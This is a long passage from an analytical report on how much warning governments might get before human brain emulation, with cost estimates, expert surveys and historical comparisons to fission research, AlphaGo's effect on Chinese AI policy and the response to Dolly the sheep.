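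Emulation could arrive abruptly without giving one group a monopoly. Suppose a thousand people in twenty countries have had their brains preserved and scanned by the time someone solves modelling. The breakthrough would be sudden, but many groups could use it. If a single government owned the only human scan, however, it could end up with a monopoly even after years of warning from animal emulations. A treaty might do more to prevent a monopoly than to prevent an abrupt arrival, for example by providing for shared access to scans.

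Eckersley and Sandberg say that whether openness makes emulation safer depends on computer security. If owners can keep control of their computers, publishing the methods and software for emulation should make it safer. If computers are always easy to break into, openness may make emulation more dangerous, because anyone who could steal enough processing time could run emulations. They think this second situation would destabilise relations between states. They tentatively lean towards the more hopeful view of security, and so towards open research and free software.

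Open research would also reduce the risk of surprise, but not remove it. If modellers publish as they go, rival governments can see which parts of the problem remain. But every government could then finish the last step at about the same time, and if there were a large hardware overhang, each could exploit it immediately. A government would find this more or less reassuring depending on how much it trusted the others.

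### What is missing now

Computing now looks less likely to be the last requirement for emulation to be met, though in 2011 it was reasonable to think it might be. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware problems for simulating a mammal's brain are memory and the speed of the links between processors, but they describe the shortage of data as a more fundamental limitation. Activity recordings and a wiring map from the same animal are exceptionally rare, and when both exist, the map often lacks the molecular labels that would help modellers set their parameters.

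The hardware for a human emulation may already exist. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 processors like Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, mainly because the brain's many synapses take up so much memory. It cites a forecast that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million such chips by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulation, all of them together could run 2,000 emulations, and one percent of them could run 20.

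There is already a small but expensive overhang. At the forum analysis's central figure of $40,000 an hour, $1 million would run one emulation for about a day. If the price halved every 18 months, as in the invented timelines, it would fall to about $40 an hour by 2041. That rate may be too fast, but a slower decline would only delay the drop. At some point during the wait for modelling, the cost of running a human emulation would fall from far above that of a skilled worker to below it.

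This evidence favours the second timeline over the first, because modelling looks much more likely than computing to come last. But the second timeline is so abrupt because modelling is waiting on an insight, which could come suddenly. A shortage of data would take longer to fix. The forum analysis estimates that a million laboratory measurements of how neurons change over time would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million of them $5 billion to $10 billion. It does not establish how many would be enough. Programmes of that size need buildings, staff and several years, and the larger one would show up in a national science budget.

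The work would also probably start with small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend working out how structure predicts function in worms, young zebrafish and flies before applying the results to mammals. If the field follows that plan, the first convincing emulations will be of animals whose brains researchers can record almost completely. Those emulations would serve as a warning, and should come well before a mouse emulation.

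The later steps could still be quick. According to the forum analysis, the rules by which neurons change probably have to be worked out only once, because most differences between individuals lie in their wiring. After that, each new brain would need a scan and a computer. Nobody has yet scanned a whole human brain in enough detail, and doing so would be a far larger job than scanning a mouse brain. Scanning could therefore be the limiting technology after all, and a mouse emulation could already be running before a human scan is finished.

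Computing could again become the last requirement to be met if these estimates assume the wrong level of detail. They assume that a model can leave out most of the molecules in a cell. If it can't, hardware that looks sufficient today would be far too weak. In Sandberg's model, emulation was unlikely ever to be feasible if it had to track the cell's proteins in full. If an experiment showed that a worm emulation fails without that much chemical detail, researchers would be discouraged, but governments would have more time.

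## How long the warning would last between a mouse and a human emulation

Once somebody had a working mouse emulation, governments would want to know how long they had before a human one. Part of the answer is arithmetic. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 1,200 times as many as a mouse's, so at the same unit prices most of the work would cost roughly 1,200 times as much. The wait, in years, is however long prices take to fall to what somebody will pay:

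W = h · log₂(R / S)

R is the cost of the human job divided by the cost of the mouse job, both at the prices of the day. S is the amount backers will spend on the human job divided by the amount spent on the mouse job. The number of years the unit price takes to halve is h. If S is at least R, there is no wait.

### A computing bill that a state could pay at once

Suppose the computers for one mouse emulation cost $1 million. Enough of the same machines for a human emulation would cost about $1.2 billion. If prices halved every 18 months, a laboratory that could never raise more than $1 million would wait about fifteen years to afford them. A large country's defence ministry could find the $1.2 billion in its existing budget.

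Processor counts scale in much the same way. Schons allows 20 graphics processors for a very simple mouse simulation, which scales to 20,000 for a human one. Slow links between so many processors might keep the first human emulation well below natural speed, which would make it less useful but would not delay it. If computing were the only constraint, there would be almost no warning between a mouse emulation and a human one.

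### The price of a neuron

Mapping is too expensive for a government to close the gap so easily. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. The human budget allows about $1.20 per neuron, a twelfth of the mouse's $14. The summary also charts the cost of mapping a neuron, which falls from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030, halving about every 3.1 years. A twelvefold fall takes 3.6 halvings, so the human map would become affordable about eleven years after the mouse map.

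Eleven years might be enough to negotiate a treaty, but that estimate is uncertain because it relies on a projected cost of $1 per neuron in 2030. Zanichelli and colleagues put recent zebrafish work at roughly $100 per neuron. If the cost fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in 2025, it halved only every 5.3 years. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months.

The wait depends as much on the budget as on the trend. Schons's version of the chart also marks budgets of $1 billion and $10 billion for a human map, which a government seems more likely to approve than $100 billion. The table gives the wait in years after a $1 billion mouse map.

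| Budget for the human map | Price needed per neuron | Halving every 9 months | Halving every 3.1 years | Halving every 5.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1.20 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| $10 billion | 12 cents | 5 | 22 | 37 |
| $1 billion | 1.2 cents | 8 | 32 | 54 |

A cheaper mouse map would also shorten the wait. The same summary lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more. At $100 million, each mouse neuron would cost about $1.40, barely above the price per neuron at which a human map would cost $100 billion. On the long-run trend, the wait would be about one year.

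Cost per neuron is an imperfect measure because neurons vary in size between species. The cost trend comes from worms, flies and fish, whose neurons are much smaller than a mammal's. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so each human neuron needs about twice as much imaging as a mouse neuron. If all costs rose in proportion, they would have to halve one more time, which takes three years on the long-run trend.

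Proofreading is harder to extrapolate. One team has imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex containing about 16,000 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that only 104 are fully proofread. According to the forum analysis, reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. Schons credits Google's PATHFINDER with an 80-fold saving, but that would still leave about two million person-years of work, so a human map will require software that can do nearly all of the checking.

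These estimates count from the mouse map, but the warning that governments would take seriously starts with a working mouse emulation. Suppose modellers needed ten years after the map to build one. On the long-run trend, the price per neuron would fall about ninefold over those ten years, and a $100 billion human map would then be little more than a year away. Biologists have had a worm map for forty years without a working worm emulation, so ten years is not an especially pessimistic guess. A government could get a long warning from the mouse map, which it would probably ignore, and then a short one from the mouse emulation.

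### What neuroscientists and forecasters expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had abstracts at COSYNE, a computational and systems neuroscience conference. About 12 percent of the memory specialists and 7 percent of the conference group who received the invitation responded. The invitation described a survey on the neuroscience of memory and gave no details of the questions, so enthusiasts for mind uploading had no special reason to take part.

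The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". Participants gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The median answers were:

| Animal | 10 percent confident | 50 percent confident | 90 percent confident |
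|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

In the middle column, a human emulation comes sixty years after a mouse emulation. That gap is much longer than the mapping arithmetic suggests for a $100 billion project, but the figure seems rough. Participants had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. The difference between two medians also isn't the same as the gap that a typical participant had in mind. The survey also closed months before Google released PATHFINDER.

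The answers still deserve weight. The participants know how hard it is to get good data from living brains, a difficulty that a calculation based on the price of mapping leaves out. Their definition was also strict, since an emulation that behaves just like its original has to keep that individual's memories. Many doubted that a scan could supply those memories at all. Although 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories are stored mainly in neurons' connections and the strengths of their synapses, the participants reached no consensus on which physical details someone would have to read to recover a memory.

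Schons is more optimistic and considers an easier target, a generic human brain. If researchers first succeed with an animal of under a million neurons, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. The gap would be roughly 10 to 20 years. But Schons would not be surprised if the mouse emulation took 10 years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would widen the gap by 10 to 40 years.

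Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has several live questions on emulation. One of them, *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), has a current estimate of November 2073 from 173 forecasters, about nine years later than the median in Sandberg's model. The forecasters are very uncertain, with a range from 2042 to 2207.

Forecasts for smaller brains depend heavily on how the question is worded. Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped* (2021) links to two questions about the worm. On one, 115 forecasters give a 33 percent chance that someone will upload a worm to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists before 2030. On the other, which requires a model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour with 90 percent accuracy, ten forecasters give a median date of 2063. On the page's main question,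 27 forecasters give a 58 percent chance that an exascale connectome will be public by June 2031. If "exascale" means an exabyte of images, that is about what Zanichelli and colleagues expect a whole mouse brain to need. None of these forecasts gives a date for a mouse emulation, so they don't by themselves provide an interval between a mouse and a human emulation.

Ten to twenty years of warning seems a sensible working assumption for a defence planner, provided that people still do most of the research and no government starts a crash programme. The survey suggests the warning could last much longer. The reasons it could be much shorter deserve more attention, because a treaty that comes too early does less harm than one that comes too late.

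### AI researchers and impatient governments

Software that only proofreads would make the price of a neuron fall faster, which moves the estimate towards the left of the first table. AI that could run the whole research programme would change the interval much more. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people, arrived tomorrow and then improved further. Tracing and proofreading would become almost free. The steps that remain depend on chemistry and biology:

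- **Modelling** would take 3 to 12 months. Researchers would have to measure how neurons respond and change, and neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them.
- **Checking the method on a mouse** would take 2 to 4 months, if it needed only one or two attempts.
- **Scanning a human brain** would take another 2 to 4 months, with a very large number of microscopes working at once.

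The total is 7 to 20 months. A rival that learned of the project only when the mouse emulation worked would have two to four months' warning, the length of the last step. These estimates are optimistic, and another part of the same analysis suggests that emulation could come several years after AGI. According to the analysis, even a superintelligence probably could not find a fundamentally faster way to scan. The information in a brain is spread over 1,200 cubic centimetres in features about 15 nanometres wide, and preparing the tissue takes several weeks regardless of the chemist's skill.

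Schons expects AI to help much less. Emulation depends on dozens of steps that must happen in order, on expensive equipment, and on skills that take years of lab work to learn. Speeding up some steps leaves the others as slow as before. Schons and the forum analysis agree that tissue sets a limit, but disagree about how much of today's delay comes from tissue and how much from people. The time people spend planning experiments, fixing instruments and waiting for grants doesn't depend on chemistry, and an AI-run laboratory with enough robots could cut most of it.

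A government could also shorten the interval by spending money before it made sense to. The forum analysis estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 190,000 electron microscopes, costing around $100 billion. With expansion microscopy, 16,000 light microscopes might be enough, for perhaps $4 billion in total. Nobody has yet built such a microscope with both the necessary speed and resolution. If engineers managed it, a government could build the microscopes while the mouse work was still under way, and start on a human brain as soon as the mouse emulation passed its tests.

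A government could even scan human brains first and keep the data until modelling caught up. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the modellers later discovered that the scan had missed an important molecule, they couldn't scan that brain again. A government with several donated brains might accept that risk. Its rivals would then see a mouse emulation without knowing that the human data had already been collected. They would be more likely to notice the microscopes, because making thousands of them would strain the suppliers of their parts.

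### What money can't easily buy

Human neural recordings would be the hardest thing to obtain quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues note that recordings from individual human neurons come only from clinical settings and cover extremely small volumes of brain.

Participants in the neuroscience survey gave a median probability of 62 percent that an emulation could in theory reproduce an individual animal's long-term memories if scientists had recorded from that animal's brain cells before preserving it. The median fell to 40 percent if the recordings came only from other members of the species. Even that lower estimate assumed detailed electrical measurements of every type of brain cell, which nobody has for humans.

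The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to collect human brain data over five years and train a model on them, although questions remain about whether it is feasible or useful. Such a digital twin need not be an emulation, but its schedule gives a sense of how long collecting human data could take. If a government began a five-year data collection only after seeing a working mouse emulation, it would use up half of a ten-year interval between mouse and human emulations before modelling could properly begin.

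Preservation is easier with a laboratory animal than with a person. The survey asked about aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the brain's structure with chemicals and stores it at low temperature, and told participants to assume it had worked perfectly. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues warn that preservation of this quality may not be routinely achievable outside a laboratory. When people donate their bodies to science, the brain usually goes without blood for some time before anyone can preserve it, and cells and synapses may be lost. A project would need donors whose deaths it could plan for, with a surgical team ready, and many countries' laws would make that difficult.

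Ethics could add years of delay. A team can delete a defective mouse emulation and try again, but a defective human emulation might be confused or in pain, and a research ethics board would be right to ask what happens to it. Zanichelli and colleagues left ethical questions out of their report, so their cost estimates exclude such reviews. These delays apply only to governments that respect the rules. If officials suspected a rival of scanning prisoners or skipping the reviews, they might feel pressure to relax their own standards, which would shorten the warning for everyone.

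### If AI gets there first

AI may give states the digital workforce they would want from emulation before emulation can. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, whereas even the optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. AGI seems very likely to come first, since AI has kept improving quickly while nobody has yet emulated a worm.

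On Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters give a 1 percent chance that emulation will be the first way to reach human-level digital intelligence. Forecasters on a related question also give a 1 percent chance that mind uploading will happen before AGI.

Brain research may itself help AI stay ahead of emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project that solved 5 to 95 percent of the problems of emulation would mostly speed up AI, because borrowing some of the brain's abilities is much easier than copying a whole brain. The MICrONS project also aimed to improve AI by borrowing from the brain, with modest results. If the argument is right, a government that raced towards emulation would probably get better AI along the way and then have less need for the emulation.

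Emulations would also be poor value compared with AI. The forum analysis estimates that one would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as a human for the same thinking, and orders of magnitude more than an AI system. Metaculus forecasters expect an hour of an emulated person's time to cost about $7,600 when the first emulation runs, well below the forum analysis's $40,000 but still far more than a skilled worker earns. Prices would fall, but AI would also be getting cheaper and better. Forecasters on a Metaculus question posted by will_aldred (2024) give a 1 percent chance that human mind uploading will have happened within five years of AGI, perhaps partly because few people with access to AGI would bother with emulation.

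The estimate of two to four months is much less alarming than it seems, because it depends on AI capable of running the entire research programme. A government with such an AI would already have most of what it wanted from emulated workers, and its rivals would worry far more about the AI than about emulation.

A shorter interval would matter more if AI became good enough to proofread brains and plan experiments but governments didn't trust it with sensitive work. They might then still want copies of particular people whose loyalty they had tested. The other case is an international agreement to halt advanced AI. The forum analysis describes a halt as unlikely, but as the main case in which emulation could be valuable. Emulation might then be the only legal way to get a large digital workforce, which would give governments a reason to race for it again. Anyone drafting the agreement would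 have to decide whether an emulated human counted as AI.

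## Nuclear fission and AlphaGo: public results followed by state programmes

Governments have reacted to published results that seemed to promise power, though none has yet had to react to a working mouse emulation. In April 1939 a journal published evidence that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and by October physicists had told officials in Germany, Britain and the United States about it. In 2016 and 2017 a program called AlphaGo beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and in July 2017 China issued a plan to lead the world in artificial intelligence. The fission result was clearly a trigger. It is harder to tell whether AlphaGo was, because China began its planning before the public had heard of the program.

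### Why physicists wanted to count neutrons

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a neutron could split a uranium atom. They published in January 1939, and within weeks physicists in Europe and America were discussing the result. Splitting one atom releases very little energy by everyday standards. A power station or a bomb needs a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from one fission cause more fissions.

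Suppose that each fission releases ν neutrons on average and that a fraction p of them go on to split another atom. Each fission then causes

k = ν · p

further fissions, and n steps later there are kⁿ. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 2, about 80 doublings will split every atom in a kilogram of uranium, which releases about as much energy as 20,000 tonnes of TNT. The reaction can keep going only if p is at least 1/ν, so anyone who knew ν could work out what share of the neutrons a reactor or a bomb could afford to lose. In January 1939 nobody knew ν.

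### Szilard's plan for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructed Szilard's actions from letters and interviews. While living in Britain, Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the government to keep the patent secret, and proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only among themselves. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he had in mind then.

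By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where Enrico Fermi of Columbia University was the leading nuclear physicist. When Szilard suggested keeping fission research secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" In a memoir printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

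On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who ran a rival laboratory in Paris. He said that bombs might be possible, that physicists might decide to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, but didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. On 16 March *Nature* published the French team's finding that fission releases neutrons, though not yet how many.

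Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. *Leo Szilard*, a biography from the US Energy Department's information office (OSTI), quotes Szilard's reaction that "the world was headed for grief". The Columbia physicists finished writing up their experiments on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers back.

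On 31 March another refugee physicist, Victor Weisskopf, cabled a plan to Paris. Laboratories would keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing. Copies would circulate privately in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan. A group in Washington promised to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr agreed to the plan although he doubted that anyone could keep such a secret.

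Joliot refused. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, blames a letter in the *Physical Review*, which appeared because it had been sent in before all the Americans had joined the pact. Weart points to an American press release that wrongly credited the Washington group with making the French discovery first. Joliot also believed in open science, and his team wanted money to develop nuclear power, which would be harder to get if others published first. The French also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia.

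That last doubt rested partly on a mistaken assumption, shared by Fermi and the French, that physicists everywhere were trying to count neutrons. Only Columbia and Paris were doing this kind of experiment. Two laboratories could have kept an agreement more easily than dozens, though each would still have had to trust the other.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of ν, which was between three and four. The Columbia group's estimate was about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible, since at least half of the neutrons would have to split another atom. With the French estimate, a chain reaction could continue even if about seven in ten neutrons were lost. The French estimate alarmed people, but it was too high, since the true value is about 2.5.

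### Small programmes first

The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and some contacted their governments. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn officials and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Weart thinks the French paper may also have prompted letters that Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists sent to their Academy of Sciences.

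The first official efforts were weak. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the German education ministry's project failed when the army drafted many of its physicists. The Army Ordnance Office took over on 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland, and used its authority to get physicists released from military service. The scientists held their first meeting on 16 September.

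In the United States, Szilard enlisted Albert Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt led to an official uranium committee in October. The committee did almost nothing. At one of its rare meetings, in April 1940, Szilard asked for help with secrecy, and an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. The US Army didn't take charge of building a bomb until 1942, more than three years after the French estimate appeared.

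Part of the delay came from what physicists still didn't know. In spring 1939, people who imagined a bomb thought it would use tons of natural uranium, which would never have worked. The important advance came a year later in Britain, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls concluded that engineers could separate enough of a rare form of uranium, U-235, to make an explosive. They did not publish their conclusion, but a British committee studied it and reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. That report helped persuade the Americans to make a serious effort.

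Fission therefore triggered state programmes in two stages. The published estimate helped scientists get meetings with officials and led to small research programmes. The large programmes depended on secret calculations, so an outsider who followed only the journals would have seen the first stage but not the second.

### What secrecy achieved, and what Flerov noticed

American physicists did eventually censor themselves. Szilard withheld one of his papers in February 1940. That spring Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow them down, and Columbia asked him to keep the result quiet. He lost his temper but complied. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption badly, gave up on carbon, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed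 the course of the war. Because of the secrecy, the French physicists who escaped to Britain, and the British who followed their lead, also stayed with deuterium.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin made the censorship systematic in the summer of 1940. Editors sent papers on fission to his committee, which cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest to a few researchers. Breit expected to print the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that authors would get the credit. One revealing paper on turning uranium into heavier elements had already appeared in June, because its authors hadn't seen its connection to bombs. As the French army was collapsing, the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

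Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own, was serving with an air force reconnaissance squadron. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals had stopped printing articles on uranium and concluded that the work had become military. In the Linda Hall Library account, he found nothing on fission from Britain, Germany or the United States for two years. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to Kurchatov, to the official in charge of wartime science, and to Stalin.

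Flerov's inference was stronger for the United States than for Britain or Germany. British and German scientists had stopped publishing anything of military interest when war broke out, so their silence on fission was weak evidence of a bomb programme. American physicists stopped publishing on fission a year and a half before their country entered the war in December 1941. Similarly, a brain-imaging centre's decision to stop sharing its data is weaker evidence of a secret programme if its country already restricts scientific publication more broadly.

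The story that Flerov, a lieutenant, alerted Stalin after reading the journals is probably too simple. According to the Nuclear Museum, Flerov urged that the stalled Soviet work resume, both at a seminar in Kazan and in a letter to Kurchatov. But Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's interest to spies, who reported soon after the German invasion that Britain and the United States were starting large projects. An archive summary attached to one of Kurchatov's letters credits both the scientists and the intelligence reports, and describes the programme that Stalin started in late 1942 or early 1943 as small.

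An earlier Soviet warning had failed. Maslov (1941) asked for a military nuclear programme in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, four months before the German invasion. The letter was his last attempt to get round leading scientists in Moscow, who had strongly criticised the idea. A minister will usually side with several eminent sceptics over one excited physicist.

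### AlphaGo and the plan that already existed

AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 280 million people in China watched live. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese player Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. Two months later, China's State Council issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which sought a first-mover advantage in AI and set a goal of world leadership by 2030.

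Many people have linked AlphaGo's victories to China's AI strategy. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* summarises a New York Times report in which two unnamed professors who had advised the government said that the Go defeats played a role. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, reports that the professors called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending more on science, and that officials immediately reconsidered their AI strategy. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, traces the whole effort to President Xi's personal reaction to the defeat.

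These accounts are less independent than they look. Quartz and Ding rely on the same two professors. The Belfer Center relies on a book by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing. Roberts and colleagues cite the same book when they attribute the Sputnik comparison to two government insiders, who may well be the same professors. In an extract published by the Asia Society, Lee describes how the victories affected people in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. The victories could have excited investors and engineers there without changing government spending.

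The evidence for earlier planning is better. In the slides *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* (2019), Wu, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, traces the plan to conversations among three senior engineers in July 2015. The table combines Wu's dates with Ding's and adds the AlphaGo matches.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Pan Yunhe and two colleagues discuss "AI 2.0" |
| 21 December 2015 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering approves a study of AI strategy |
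| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo plays Lee Sedol |
| 22 March 2016 | The study group meets and decides to ask the state for a major programme |
| May 2016 | The group submits its proposal |
| July 2016 | National leaders respond to the proposal; a list of 15 state megaprojects omits AI |
| February 2017 | The government adds AI as the sixteenth |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo plays Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues the plan |

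The academy approved the study a month before DeepMind, the Google-owned company behind AlphaGo, announced the program in *Nature*. Wu was looking back from 2019 and came from the same university as Pan, so he may have wanted to credit the engineers, but a newspaper report from the week of the match supports him. *围棋人机大战* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) collected reactions from delegates to China's annual political meetings on the day of Lee's first loss. Pan told the reporters that the academy was already rolling out an AI 2.0 plan to seize the technological high ground. The draft five-year plan before the delegates also named AI as a source of growth.

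Other branches of government had started too. In 2015 the State Council called for more AI development as part of its "Internet Plus" policy. *“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*, a three-year plan to carry that out, aimed to create a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan by 2018. Ding calls it a myth that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 document. A month before that document's release, Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund.

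So AlphaGo didn't start the planning, though it may have made it a higher priority. Roberts and colleagues find that Chinese policies before 2016 treated AI as one useful technology among many, whereas the 2017 plan made it a national strategy. A week after Lee's last game, the study group decided to petition the state. Wu attributes the decision to a leader's advice to produce useful results along the way and doesn't mention Go, but everyone in the room had presumably followed the match. One delegate had told Gao and colleagues that the match might act as a detonator for the field.

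The Ke Jie match is a much weaker candidate for a trigger. *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*, a New York Times text reprinted by AI Business, mentions the match directly before the remark about a Sputnik moment and a new flow of funds. But AI had already been a megaproject for three months when the match took place. The plan also had to pass a reform committee, the State Council and the Communist Party's top leadership, so officials had probably written most of it before the match. The authorities blocked live video of the match in China at the last minute, so the case for AI did not depend on the broadcast.

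Other possible causes include lobbying by scientists, which continued throughout. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2016) reported that its vice president, Tan Tieniu, called for a long-term national plan that August. Ding also finds that Chinese planners paid close attention to American AI strategy. On this evidence, AlphaGo was probably only a weak trigger, bringing forward a plan that China would have issued anyway, though perhaps with less money and a lower rank.

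South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, was more explicit. Two days after Lee's final game, she announced about $860 million for AI by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her as calling the country "ironically lucky" to have had the "AlphaGo shock". But officials can hardly have drawn up a four-year budget in two days. They probably already had a proposal and used the match as an occasion to announce it.

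Whether this was a state race depends on why governments hurried. The Chinese plan described AI as a new focus of international competition, and the New York Times reported alarm in the American defence establishment. But Ding judges that the main immediate motive was economic benefit, and a country can want a bigger AI industry without fearing that a rival will build one first.

### What turns a result into a trigger

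Together, these cases suggest that governments act on a published result only if officials want what it could lead to and someone can tell them roughly how much work remains. A rival must also look capable of getting there first. Officials must trust the people who bring them the news, and those people's most eminent colleagues must not be contradicting them.

In 1935 Szilard had a military use in mind and access to the British government, but he had no reaction that worked. Maslov had a military use and a possible enemy in mind, but he could not persuade other scientists. In 1939 physicists who believed a chain reaction was possible could show doubters a measured value of ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission, and Hitler's Germany had just become a rival. Even then, most physicists thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all.

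War also affected how quickly states responded. The German army acted on the day the fighting started, while the neutral United States left its committee idle. Szilard made much the same arguments for secrecy in the spring of 1940 as he had in 1939, but his colleagues accepted them only as France fell.

AlphaGo needed less explaining than fission, because a minister who couldn't follow a paper on neutrons could see a machine beat a champion at a game that Chinese people have played for thousands of years. Nobody had a measure like ν for judging how far Go was from factories or weapons, but one delegate, the chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, expected large-scale use of AI within three to five years. Pan's academy was already running a study through which the excitement could reach the leadership.

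| | Fission | AlphaGo | Fly and mouse maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could see a use | Physicists first, then armies | Industry, police and armed forces | Doctors and AI researchers; very few people for emulation |
| How soon | Years, if ever; in fact six | Three to five years for large-scale use | Probably decades for a human emulation |
| What anyone could calculate | Whether enough neutrons remained | Very little | The cost of mapping, but not of modelling |
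| Who told the government | Physicists in several countries | An academy with a study in progress | Mostly laboratories seeking grants |

The brain maps score poorly on nearly every row, which is consistent with the mild official responses to them. They are most obviously weak on the third row, because neuroscientists have no number for modelling comparable to ν, which a physicist could measure to tell whether a chain reaction was plausible.

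Access to officials is less of an obstacle, at least in China. When the government formed an expert committee for its AI plan in September 2016, it chose the dean of a brain-inspired intelligence institute as a member, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). Researchers at the same university later ran the simulation of 86 billion neurons. Brain science was also on the July 2016 list of megaprojects, seven months before AI was added and eight years before the complete fly brain map was published. Chinese officials could have heard about emulation from people they already consulted.

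They have asked for better AI. A 2020 call for proposals under the AI plan, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, invited teams to study detailed recordings from the cortex, work out how its circuits operate, and build artificial networks of at least a million neurons inspired by them. American intelligence officials had paid for the mouse cortex map for much the same reason. Such programmes already employ some of the people an emulation project would need, so they could turn into emulation projects if someone showed that emulation worked.

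A mouse emulation that passed strict tests would come much closer to the conditions of 1939. Officials could see what a human version might do without understanding synapses, and they could make a rough estimate of the cost of the remaining work by scaling up from the mouse. That estimate could mislead them as badly as the French estimate of ν misled physicists, particularly if emulating human neurons required measurements that nobody had. But it would be simple enough to fit on one page of a briefing, and the mouse's builders would have a strong reason to include it because they would need money for the next step.

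## Dolly the sheep and mirror bacteria: warnings followed by restraint

Governments sometimes respond to a scientific result by forbidding what it might lead to. In February 1997 a British newspaper reported that scientists in Scotland had cloned an adult sheep, and nine days later President Clinton barred federal agencies from paying for attempts to clone people. In December 2024 a group of biologists asked that no one build mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Neither announcement set off a race between states, as the discovery of fission had. But no state had much to gain from a cloned person or a mirror bacterium, so these cases are better evidence of how fast governments can agree on rules than of whether they would give up something they badly wanted.

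### One lamb from 277 eggs

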